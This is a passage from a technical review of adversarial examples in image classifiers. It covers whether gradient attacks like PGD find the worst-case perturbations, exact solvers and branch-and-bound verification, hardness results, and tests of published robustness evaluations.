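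That conclusion does not follow, because the search stops at the decision boundary and not at a maximum. Suppose an image has two pixels, changed by a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(a + b − 1)). The label becomes wrong once a + b reaches 1. One run may raise only the first pixel and stop at (1, 0), while another stops at (0.5, 0.5). At both points, lowering any changed pixel would restore the correct label. With α = 0.1, the objective is 0.593 at the first point and 0.643 at the second, but its only peak is at (1, 1), because it rises with both a and b throughout the square.

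The different endpoints show that many different perturbations can fool the classifier. The measurements by Mądry and colleagues are better evidence for separate maxima, because their runs continued until the loss levelled off and the loss dipped between the final images.

Zarzecki and Arabas then compared seven global optimisation methods, each with 500 candidate perturbations and up to 500 rounds. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.2 and α = 0.1, the success rate ranged from 53.25% to 97.40%. With a budget of 0.01, it never exceeded about 5% at any penalty.

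Differential evolution fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 59.74% of images at a budget of 0.1 with the penalty (α = 0.1), but on only 28.57% without it (α = 0). This is odd, because removing the penalty lets the search concentrate on cross-entropy and should have helped. Every success on CIFAR-10 without the penalty came at the first count, so the random starting perturbations had probably fooled the classifier already and the search added nothing. The low success rates may therefore reflect the search settings more than the number of adversarial examples that existed.

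### A convergence proof for wide random networks

Mathematical analysis can cover a whole class of networks, provided that the class is simple enough. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that PGD approaches a local maximum of the loss on a certain kind of untrained network. The network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and a single output f:

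f(x) = Σ a_r · log(1 + exp(w_r · x)), summed over the m units.

The weights w_r are random Gaussians with variance 1/d, and each a_r is 1/√m or −1/√m at random. The attacker maximises the squared error (y − f)², where y is the correct output. The budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and each step follows the gradient rather than its sign.

The proof requires a hidden layer with at least about d^(5/2) units, a small budget, a still smaller step size η, and an output that stays a minimum distance from y for every perturbation within the budget. With high probability, PGD then comes within about √η of a local maximum in a number of steps proportional to 1/η². If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the attack converges exactly to the maximum.

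In this argument, the attack starts at a random point in the ball of allowed images. The gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every step raises the loss until the image reaches the surface. The attack then follows the part of the gradient that runs along the surface, which keeps raising the loss until the image is near a point where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that such points are maxima or minima, never saddle points, and that the attack does not get stuck near the minima.

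In general, the theorem guarantees only a local maximum. But Deng and colleagues show that if the budget is small enough, there is only one, because the gradient points in almost the same direction everywhere in the ball. PGD then finds the highest loss within the budget.

The conditions are far from those of a typical attack. For MNIST, d is 784, so the required width is about 17 million units if the unspecified constant is 1. Training also breaks the assumption about the output, because it is meant to bring f close to y, where the gradient of (y − f)² vanishes. Deng and colleagues expect the loss surface to become much more complicated as training continues, and think cycles may appear. In their experiments with a deeper network on MNIST, PGD easily left low-loss starting points early in adversarial training but had much more difficulty after many epochs.

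### One step on a random network

For another class of random networks, an attack needs only one step. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x), summed over k hidden units,

where each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random, the weights w_ℓ are Gaussian with variance 1/d and ψ is the activation function. The sign of f gives the class, and the input has length √d.

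The output f(x) and the length of its gradient are both typically of moderate, constant size, however large d is. The gradient changes slowly, by about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the network is almost linear over distances much shorter than √d. A gradient step that pushes f towards the opposite sign therefore changes the output at a nearly constant rate, and the step needed to reverse the sign does not grow with d.

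With ReLU units, the output and the length of the gradient are both typically about 0.71, so the attack has to move the input a distance of about 1. An input with 3,072 numbers has length √3072, or about 55, so the perturbation is less than 2% as long as the input. The loss has hardly any large local variations over so short a distance, so they can't trap the attack.

For smooth activation functions, the theorem allows any width up to nearly exponential in d, but for ReLU the width must also exceed d by a factor of about log² d. Daniely and Schacham had already proved that gradient descent with many steps works on ReLU networks much narrower than d, so a small range of widths near d remained open. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result to more activation functions.

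Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers, using 100 networks of each size and 100 inputs per network. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a single step changed the sign for every input. Deeper networks needed larger values of d and k to reach 100%.

Neither proof applies to trained networks, whose weights depend on the training data and on each other. Even normally trained networks are less linear over a typical budget than the random networks. Mądry and colleagues found that, on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 32.7%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 3.5%. So for at least 29% of the test images, one full-length step failed even though an adversarial example existed.

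Single-step attacks are even less effective after adversarial training, leaving a network of the same design with 56.1% accuracy, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps. Bubeck and colleagues say it is an open challenge to explain theoretically why adversarially trained networks resist one-step attacks, and why networks trained only on one-step attacks still fail against longer ones.

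## Exact solvers and the adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss

No number of restarts can reveal how high the loss is at a maximum that a gradient attack never reaches. For small ReLU networks, an exact solver given enough time will either find an adversarial example within the perturbation budget or prove that none exists. Researchers have used such solvers to re-examine images on which gradient attacks failed.

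### Linear pieces and branch and bound

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Images with the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs form a region. Within that region the network only computes weighted sums, so the margin for any one wrong class is a linear function of the pixels. Finding the highest margin in the region is therefore a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

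The number of regions makes exact solving difficult. A network with N ReLUs has 2^N possible activation patterns, or about 4.7 × 10²¹ for only 72 ReLUs. Many of these never occur within the perturbation budget, but the rest are still too many for a solver to check one at a time.

Branch and bound avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs individually. As *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the solver first computes a rough upper limit on the margin by which a wrong class can outscore the correct one anywhere within the perturbation budget. It does this by allowing the ReLUs a wider range of outputs than they can produce. If the limit is negative, no adversarial example exists. If it is positive, an adversarial example may still not exist, so the solver picks one ReLU and treats its active and inactive cases as separate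 problems. That ReLU is linear in each case, which usually tightens the limit. The solver discards every case with a negative limit and keeps splitting the others until none are left or it finds an adversarial example.

For example, let u be a change between −1 and 1 and let the margin be

g(u) = max(0, u) + max(0, −u) − 1.2.

Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the first upper limit is 0.8, which is above zero and can't rule out an attack. The solver then splits on the sign of u. The second ReLU outputs zero if u is positive, and the first does if u is negative, so the limit falls to −0.2 in both cases. Both limits are below zero, so no allowed change fools this classifier.

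In the two-pixel example with a narrow corner, the margin contains a single ReLU. A solver splits on whether that ReLU is active, which leaves two linear problems with highest margins of −0.25 and +1.25. By solving both, it finds the corner that gradient ascent from the centre never reaches.

Solvers differ mainly in how they split and how they compute the limits. Reluplex, an early one, splits on the ReLUs whose constraints its trial solutions violate most often, according to *When to Trust AI* (2023). Another approach hands the whole network to a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, which handles problems where some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input h between l and u and output y, it adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

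y ≥ 0, y ≥ h, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ h − l·(1 − s).

Setting s to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal h.

### Why exact search is hard

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) notes that this verification problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example is easy, but an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also provide a fast way to solve a large family of other problems with no known fast method.

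A small construction shows why. Take a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions, such as "p is true, q is true or r is false". Let each variable be a pixel x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and let the margin be

g = Σ min(1, s_c) − m · Σ min(x_i, 1 − x_i) − m + 1/2.

The term s_c is the sum of the three conditions in clause c, which is p + q + (1 − r) in the example. ReLUs can compute both minimums, because min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s) and min(x, 1 − x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1). An assignment that satisfies every clause gives a margin of 1/2. If no such assignment exists, the margin never rises above −1/2, because the second sum penalises pixel values between 0 and 1 by at least as much as they can add to the clauses. This network with one hidden layer therefore has an adversarial example exactly when the puzzle has a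 solution, and no known algorithm solves all such puzzles quickly.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, derive a similar result for classifiers based on quadratic polynomials, so the hardness is not limited to ReLUs.

Worst-case hardness limits the size of the networks that exact solvers can check in practice, though it doesn't make every trained network hard to check. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred ReLUs. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) proposed a compromise that optimises directly over linear regions without covering all of them. In 17 of 18 experiments, it found closer adversarial examples than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, by up to 9%.

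### How close the closest adversarial examples are

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to measure how far a gradient attack falls short of the best possible result. Their MNIST network had three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They trained a second copy adversarially. They tried to turn each of ten test images into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per network.

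Each search began with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a logit-based method that looks for the smallest change that produces the target label. Reluplex then repeatedly narrowed the range of possible distances to the closest adversarial example until it was less than 0.001 wide. The table gives average distances, measured as the largest change to any pixel, for the searches that finished in time.

| Network | Searches finished | Carlini–Wagner attack | Closest example | Average gap |
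|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

In many cases, the difference was larger than the average, with the closest adversarial example 30% or 40% nearer than the best one the gradient attack had found. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to their attack's gradient descent stopping at a local minimum of its objective. In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the closest adversarial example for most target labels.

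They then moved the original image a small step towards the closest example and ran gradient descent again, and this time it converged to that example. Random steps before the attack made little difference. Geometry probably explains much of the contrast, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random step typically moves it only about 1/√784, or 1/28, as far in any chosen direction as a step of the same length aimed that way. Gradient descent could therefore find the closest example from the right starting point, but an attacker who doesn't already know that example is unlikely to start there.

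A gap of this size can change whether an image is judged robust. If the closest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.06 but the attack finds one only at 0.10, an evaluator who relies on the attack will wrongly call the image robust at every budget in between. Carlini and colleagues report gaps only for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and PGD's could be smaller or larger. They read the 12% average as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks come close to the best possible, but the individual gaps of 30% to 40% support it much less.

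The 90 searches also covered only ten images, and when the attack did badly on one target label, it tended to do badly on other labels for the same image. On the adversarially trained network, the closest examples for the digit 9 were between 21% and 47% closer to the original image than the attack's. Ten images are too few to show how common such cases are.

The solver also tested adversarial training in a way that gradient masking could not distort. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. In seven of the 35, however, the closest example was nearer on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. The average gap between the distance the gradient attack found and the solver's minimum was about 12% on both networks, so training had pushed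 the adversarial examples further away without making this attack noticeably worse at finding them.

### An "eight" that only the solver could change

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a fixed budget. Its method computes the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take under any allowed change to the input, and trains the network so that these ranges rule out as many wrong labels as possible.

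They attacked one of the resulting MNIST networks on the 1,365th test image, a handwritten 8, with a budget of 0.1. PGD took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, but the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight". A mixed-integer solver then found an image within the same budget that the network classified as a "two".

Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, PGD's worst image and the solver's image. They suggest two reasons why PGD missed the solver's image (the "two"). First, the image lies in a corner of the allowed region, and PGD took steps that were too long to settle there, so it bounced between the edges. Second, over a large part of the region, the gradient points towards PGD's image instead of the solver's.

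The second reason is more convincing. The allowed region appears as a diamond in the plot. Two perturbations that share some pixel limits and take opposite limits elsewhere both lie at corners of such a diamond, so PGD's image is at a corner too. Long steps also don't prevent an attack that uses sign steps from reaching a corner, because projection clips each pixel separately and holds it at its limit while its derivative points outwards. A gradient that leads elsewhere from most starting points is enough to explain the result, as in the two-pixel example.

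Ten restarts are too few to show that the "two" is hard to reach. Even if a quarter of all starting points led to it, ten runs would all miss it about 6% of the time. Gowal and colleagues also report results for a different network, their best at this budget. Its error rate on the 10,000 test images was 2.11% under PGD, and the solver gave an upper bound of 2.23%. PGD could therefore have missed existing adversarial examples, as it did for the "eight", on at most 12 images, and the solver may have run out of its ten-minute limit on some of those.

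### A semidefinite attack on a two-layer network

Awasthi and colleagues found a much higher rate of missed adversarial examples with a method that neither follows the input gradient nor searches every linear piece. It works on networks with one hidden layer and starts from the fact that

max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, where |t| is the largest value of y·t for y between −1 and 1.

Substituting this into the margin gives some terms that are easy to maximise and a sum of products of pixel changes and the new variables y. Maximising such a sum is hard in general, so the method replaces each variable with a vector and each product with an inner product. This gives a semidefinite program, in which every local maximum is also global. To turn the vectors back into pixel changes, the attack projects them onto many random directions and keeps the best result. If the semidefinite program's highest value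 is negative, the image has no adversarial example within the budget used.

Awasthi and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The semidefinite attack fooled the network on 244 (30.5%) of 800 randomly chosen images on which PGD had failed, and on 297 of 300 images on which PGD had succeeded. Each semidefinite program took about 200 seconds to solve. To save time, they tried only the runner-up class as a target, so the full method would probably have found more adversarial examples. The images they show suggest that the semidefinite attack often changes a few well-chosen areas, while PGD's changes are more spread out.

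The 30% figure is hard to interpret because Awasthi and colleagues don't state how many steps or restarts PGD used. A short run could have ended before the loss levelled off, in which case many of the 244 images would be weak evidence of local maxima. On the public MNIST challenge at the same budget, the best later attack lowered accuracy only 4.5 points further than a single 100-step run of PGD. A weak baseline probably accounts for part of the difference, and the shallower network may account for some of the rest. Running PGD with several hundred restarts on the same 800 images would show how much is due to the baseline.

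### Branch and bound as an attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, began with much stronger gradient attacks. They tested eight networks on 10,000 images each, using AutoAttack and two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. When every attack failed on an image, they tried to prove robustness with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and then with a mixed-integer solver. They call an image hard if every attack failed and neither method proved robustness.

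Their own method, BaB-Attack, looks for adversarial examples on the hard images by searching over patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The table excludes images that the networks misclassified without any attack.

| Network | Budget | Proven robust | Fooled by standard attacks | Hard | Fooled by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
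| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |
| G (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 5,015 | 1,071 | 0 | not run |
| H (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 2,243 | 463 | 1 | not run |

BaB-Attack settled 88 of the 3,200 hard images on networks A to F. A mixed-integer solver with the same one-hour limit per image settled 56. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found only seven adversarial examples on these images, even with more queries than usual and 20 restarts.

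BaB-Attack runs two searches at once. One works down the tree of possible patterns, splitting each case on eight ReLUs at a time into 256 new cases and favouring those with the highest upper limit on the margin. The other starts from near misses, which are images from PGD and other attacks that almost fool the network. It keeps most ReLUs in the state they have at a near miss, frees those whose state differs between near misses, and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the best image under these restrictions.

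On network B, the search down the tree fooled the network on 6 of the 616 hard images. Adding the search from near misses raised this to 31, and the full attack reached 32. Zhang and colleagues also reran PGD from the near misses, but this didn't help because earlier attacks had already optimised those images. PGD had therefore often stopped at an image whose ReLU pattern was partly right, and following the local gradient did not lead to the remaining changes.

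When BaB-Attack failed to change the label, it still usually brought the image closer to the decision boundary than PGD or AutoAttack had. This held on all four networks for which Zhang and colleagues plot the results. On the images where BaB-Attack came closer, PGD had therefore not found the highest maximum, even after 500 restarts.

### Images neither attacked nor certified

BaB-Attack left 3,112 images on networks A to F unsettled, so the true robust accuracy of these networks is known only to within a range. The range is narrow for network A (81.71% to 81.98%) but wider for network E (44.35% to 53.43%) and network F (9.00% to 20.81%).

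Size alone does not explain these differences. Networks C, D, E and G have the same layers and the same budget, but the number of hard images ranges from 0 on G to 914 on E. G was trained with a method that directly improves a provable bound, which makes a network much easier to verify. This method also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which is 60.86% for G compared with 74.18% for E.

Network G is unusual in that, for every image it classified correctly, either the standard gradient attacks found an adversarial example or the network was proven robust. The attacks therefore succeeded on every one of these images that had an adversarial example.

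Verifiers have improved since those counts. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes branch and bound as the backbone of several advanced tools, including α,β-CROWN, which came first in a 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). α,β-CROWN's developers say that a new technique cut the problem size and running time by more than half on one task, verifying neural networks that certify the stability of control systems. A new run might well settle some of the 3,112 images.

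The competition's scores don't measure the share of unsettled images. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues then scale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100, even if every tool left some of them unsettled. The time limits are also short, averaging 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100.

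### Solver results and clustered maxima

These results are compatible with the narrow clusters of loss values that Mądry and colleagues found with 100,000 restarts per image. On networks A to F, the standard attacks found adversarial examples for 13,430 images, and BaB-Attack found them for 88 more. The standard attacks therefore succeeded on 99.3% of the images known to have an adversarial example. If every unsettled image also had one, the share would fall to 81%.

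The restart experiment covered only ten images. The 88 images that BaB-Attack fooled make up about 0.15% of the 60,000 tests on those six networks, so a sample of ten would most likely contain none. Restarts can also miss a maximum that few starting points lead to. If no more than 0.6% of starting points lead to it, even 500 runs have at least a 5% chance of missing it, and the share of such starting points can be far smaller, as in the constructed example with a narrow corner. Trained networks may not behave the same way, but the small step that helped gradient descent on Reluplex's examples, when random steps did not, suggests that some do.

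Researchers could measure the share of successful starting points directly by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, such as the "eight", on which a solver has found an adversarial example. A share of 1% would mean that ordinary restarts can solve the problem, while no successes would confirm that the adversarial example is isolated.

The effect of network size on isolated maxima is less clear. The theory for very wide random networks suggests that width removes them when the budget is small enough. If so, the tiny network that Carlini and colleagues tested would exaggerate the problem. The solver results can't confirm this, because larger networks are also harder to search. At the same budget, network A had 47 hard images and the larger network B had 616. BaB-Attack fooled A on 43% of its hard images but B on only 5%. Either a smaller share of B's hard images have adversarial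 examples, or the search ran out of time more often before finding them.

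## Attacks with no size limit that still fail

Exact solvers can prove that a gradient attack missed an adversarial example, but only on small networks. On a network of any size, an evaluator can guarantee that an adversarial example exists by removing the limit on how much the attack can change the image. Pintor and colleagues test attacks this way. If an attack still fails, the cause must be its search. They call this failure "unreachable misclassification".

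### Why the search must be at fault

Without a perturbation budget, an attack may produce any image of the right size with pixel values between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so an attack that starts from a picture of a cat may end at any of the 9,000 test images from the other classes. Any reasonably accurate classifier gives most of these a label other than "cat". Each of those counts as a success, because the attack only has to change the label. They are adversarial only in a loose sense, since the classifier usually labels them correctly.

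When an attack with no size limit fails, there was an adversarial example to find, but the failure alone isn't enough to identify why the attack missed it. The attack may have had a zero gradient, taken too few steps, cycled or stopped at a local maximum. Pintor and colleagues focus mainly on local optima, particularly flat regions of the loss.

The test is the last of six checks that they propose for finding faults in an evaluation.

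| Check | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Approximate the faulty part on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies widely very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The run found an adversarial image but returned another | Return the best image found |
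| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving at the end | Take more or longer steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in network but not the real one | Use a loss that covers the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no size limit fails | Use a different loss |

The evaluator makes the first two checks on a small sample of images before the attack, and the next three afterwards. If none of them explains why the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the size limit and repeats the attack on a small sample. One failure in that sample is enough to trigger this sixth check. Pintor and colleagues used samples of ten images.

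### Results on defences with known faults

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences, most of which other researchers had already broken. The original attack on defensive distillation, where the gradient rounds to zero, failed on all ten images even without a size limit. The original attack also failed on all ten images against Deep Neural Rejection, the defence with an extra class for suspicious images, and they found that some runs got trapped in the extra class. Against k-winners-take-all, it failed on four of the ten.

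The result for ensemble diversity shows that the number and size of an attack's steps can still limit how far it changes an image when there is no explicit size limit. The original attack's ten short steps could change a pixel by at most 0.03, less than the 0.031 budget that the test was supposed to remove. It failed on three of the ten images. With 100 steps, the check no longer triggered, so those failures do not show whether the attack was stuck in local maxima.

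The two controls were ordinary networks, one of them adversarially trained. Plain PGD with no size limit fooled both on all ten images. It took 100 steps of 0.03, enough to move a pixel across its full range three times. An Android malware detector also passed the test. It is a linear classifier, so its gradient is the same everywhere and an attack cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. A neural network that detects Windows malware failed the test on three of ten samples.

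### Six robust image classifiers

Pintor and colleagues then tested six image classifiers with published claims of robustness, by Stutz, Carmon, Ding, Rebuffi, Sehwag, Wu and their colleagues. They attacked each with Auto-PGD, using cross-entropy and the DLR loss. With no size limit, the attack failed on all ten images for the Stutz model and on two to five for each of the others. They concluded that the models' robustness claims "might be unreliable".

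Ten images give only a rough estimate of how often the attack fails. At 95% confidence, four failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate from about 12% to 74%. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a rate as low as 69%, and zero failures on the adversarially trained control are compatible with a rate as high as 31%.

Pintor and colleagues do not give the number of steps or say whether the attacks aimed at particular classes, though these settings also matter. They define the unlimited attack as one with an infinite budget, which would still keep pixel values between 0 and 1. But their pseudocode omits the projection altogether, so pixel values could move outside that range.

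Auto-PGD is also an awkward choice for this test because it normally sets its first step to twice the budget. If the program kept the step of about 0.063 that it uses for a budget of 8/255, the attack could cross the whole pixel range in 16 steps. If it treated the budget as 1, the first step would send every pixel with a non-zero derivative to 0 or 1, and the attack would continue from an image unlike anything in the training data. Neither version has a size limit in practice, but the second could easily fail where the first succeeds.

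### A network trained to lose confidence

The Stutz model is an extreme case because its training deliberately flattens the network's output away from the data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, wanted a network that becomes unsure about altered images, so that it can reject any image whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. During training, an attack alters half of the images in each batch. If d is the largest change to any pixel and there are K classes, the network learns to output the probabilities

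λ · (one-hot label) + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − min(1, d/ε))^10.

For an unaltered image, λ is 1 and the true class should get all the probability. With ten classes, its share falls to 0.41 when d is a tenth of the budget, 0.15 at a quarter and 0.101 at a half. At the full budget, every class gets 0.1. About 82% of the total rise in cross-entropy therefore occurs in the first quarter of the budget and less than 1% in the second half, so an attack that starts far from the original image, or moves far from it in one long step, has almost no slope to follow.

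Attacking the logits, which solved the problem on distilled networks, would help little here. When all ten probabilities are close to 0.1, gradients pass through the softmax well, but the logits hardly change when the pixels do.

To make progress, Stutz and colleagues needed an attack that keeps a step only if it raises the probability of the most likely wrong class, and otherwise shortens the step. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, this attack raised the model's error to 95.0% when the model could not reject images. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every image, although the model classified many of them with low confidence.

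Pintor and colleagues report 90% robust accuracy for the same defence. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 89.9%, so their attack fooled it on almost none of the images it had classified correctly. Their budget of 8/255 is slightly larger than 0.03, so it allows every adversarial example that Stutz and colleagues found. If both groups tested equivalent networks, the defence's true robust accuracy without rejection is at most about 5%.

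Another possibility is that the 90% includes rejected images, since Pintor and colleagues do not say how they treated rejection. Even then it would be far too high, because Stutz and colleagues combined seven kinds of attack and raised the error to 68.4% even when only confident mistakes counted.

In their tests on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the measured error depended heavily on the search method. The error, again counting only confident mistakes, was 2.6% after 300 steps without the rule for rejecting bad steps, hardly above the 2.1% on unaltered images. With the rule and 1,000 steps, it reached 22.8%. It also depended on the starting point. After 2,000 steps, the error was 23.3% for runs from the original image but only 5.2% for runs from random points. Combining all attacks and restarts raised the error to 39.1%. For a network with standard adversarial training,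 a single run gave an error of 52.1%, close to the combined result of 56.0%.

The flat region extends beyond the training budget. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, the network's confidence dropped quickly and stayed low until the image was close to a real 7. On CIFAR-10, attacks that started from random noise and could change each pixel by up to 0.03 never produced a confident label. Images of other classes exist within the allowed range, but the gradient gives little indication of their direction from far away.

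This explains why an unlimited attack would rarely reach a confident wrong label. It doesn't fully explain ten failures out of ten if any wrong label counted as a success, because the attack by Stutz and colleagues found images with low-confidence wrong labels very close to the originals. Pintor and colleagues may have counted rejected images as failures, or Auto-PGD's long first steps may have taken it into a region where the true class still scored slightly higher than the others.

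### Whether the published figures are unreliable

The results on the seven broken defences support Pintor and colleagues' warning. Across the original, automated and repaired attacks, 13 evaluations failed the unlimited test on at least one image. All 13 overstated robust accuracy within the budget by at least about nine percentage points. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because their evaluations were known to be wrong, so almost any check that triggered on them would have looked accurate.

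Searching without a limit is also a different problem from searching within a small budget, and an attack can fail at one while solving the other exactly. Suppose that changing one pixel by u gives the margin

g(u) = max( −0.2 − |u − 0.3|, 0.3 − 4|u − 0.9| ).

With a budget of 0.1, an attack starting from u = 0 moves to u = 0.1 and stops at a margin of −0.4, the highest within the budget, so the evaluator is right to call the image robust. Without a budget, the attack gets stuck at a peak at u = 0.3, where the margin is −0.2, although every u close to 0.9 fools the classifier.

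An attack that stalls within the budget can still succeed once the budget is removed. In the two-pixel example, the attack that stalled at (1, 1) keeps climbing the same gentle slope and changes the label just past (4/3, 4/3). The evaluation therefore passes the unlimited test even though its result within the budget is wrong.

Later attacks within the budget are therefore better evidence, and they hardly changed the Carmon model's robust accuracy. Auto-PGD alone, on 100 images, and the full AutoAttack gave figures about half a point apart. The difference would probably be much larger if the model resembled the seven broken defences. Similar models also showed little change. When Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks, robust accuracy fell less than one point below AutoAttack's figure on each of ten leading models.

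These results make large errors in the figures unlikely for conventionally trained robust models, but they don't prove that the figures are exact, because all of these attacks could miss the same images. The Stutz model is an exception, but the unreliable figure is the 90% that Pintor and colleagues measured, not the much lower ones that Stutz and colleagues published.

A test that guarantees an adversarial example exists within the budget would avoid the mismatch. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a test, which modifies the defended network so that any correct attack must be able to break it, then checks whether the evaluator's attack does. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, whereas the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. An attack that passes could still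 stall on the unmodified network, but the evaluator has at least tested it within the intended budget.

### Making pictures by climbing a class score

Other experiments with large changes were much more successful. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used targeted PGD on adversarially trained networks to turn pictures of one thing into pictures of another by minimising the cross-entropy for a chosen class. The results visibly resembled that class. For example, horses gained a zebra's stripes.

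Their limits on the straight-line distance from the starting image were very loose. In one set of examples, they trained the network with a limit of 3.5 and then attacked it with a limit of 300, using 500 steps of length 1. An image with 224 by 224 pixels and three colours has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than √150,528, or about 388, apart, so a limit of 300 excludes few images.

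Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures by starting from blurry random images and taking 60 steps towards a chosen class. They drew the starting images from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as that class's training images. They assessed the results with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate network labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the collection. On ImageNet, their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22.

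Santurkar and colleagues note that the Inception Score may overrate their method, because adversarial images often fool other networks too. Their ImageNet images scored much worse than BigGAN's on a measure that compares the whole collection with real photographs (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). They also do not report how often an attack reached its chosen class, so their work shows that gradient ascent can move far from its starting image and still reach the target class, but not how many runs stall.

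Robust classifiers can also steer other image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and a classifier's gradient can push each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures when the classifier is adversarially trained, and attributes this to more informative gradients. Much of the picture comes from the diffusion model, so this result is weaker evidence about what gradient ascent can reach by itself.

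### Reconciling the failures with the pictures

Step size is one of several differences that could explain why climbing worked for Santurkar and colleagues but often failed for Pintor and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Santurkar and colleagues took steps of length 0.5 along the gradient. If Auto-PGD starts with sign steps of 0.063 and changes all 3,072 values, each of those steps has a length of about 3.5, seven times as long. A long step can move an image past the region where the gradient is reliable. The adversarially trained control fits this explanation only partly, because plain PGD fooled it on every image with sign steps of 0.03, which are still more than three times as long as Santurkar and colleagues' steps.

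Whether the attack is targeted may also matter. An untargeted cross-entropy attack can stall at a point where several classes share the probability and the true class is still narrowly ahead. A targeted attack has to keep raising the probability of one chosen class until it exceeds all the others. If Pintor and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, some of their failures may have been stalls of this kind, which targeted attacks could have avoided.

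The networks also differed. Santurkar and colleagues trained theirs to resist changes of limited straight-line length, whereas Pintor and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models under a per-pixel limit. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse-and-zebra classifier with a per-pixel limit instead, it no longer gave convincing translations, apparently because it had learned to associate horses with blue sky. Painting in a blue sky may well have changed the label, which is all that the unlimited test requires, so the poor translations don't show that the attack stalled.

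Running both methods from the same images on one of the five conventional models would show which difference matters most. If short, targeted steps reached another class every time, the failures that Pintor and colleagues saw would be due to Auto-PGD's settings. If those runs also stalled, the network would have low local maxima far outside the budget. Neither its robust accuracy nor examples of successful attacks would reveal them.

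## Gradient ascent from noise and the size of the reachable set

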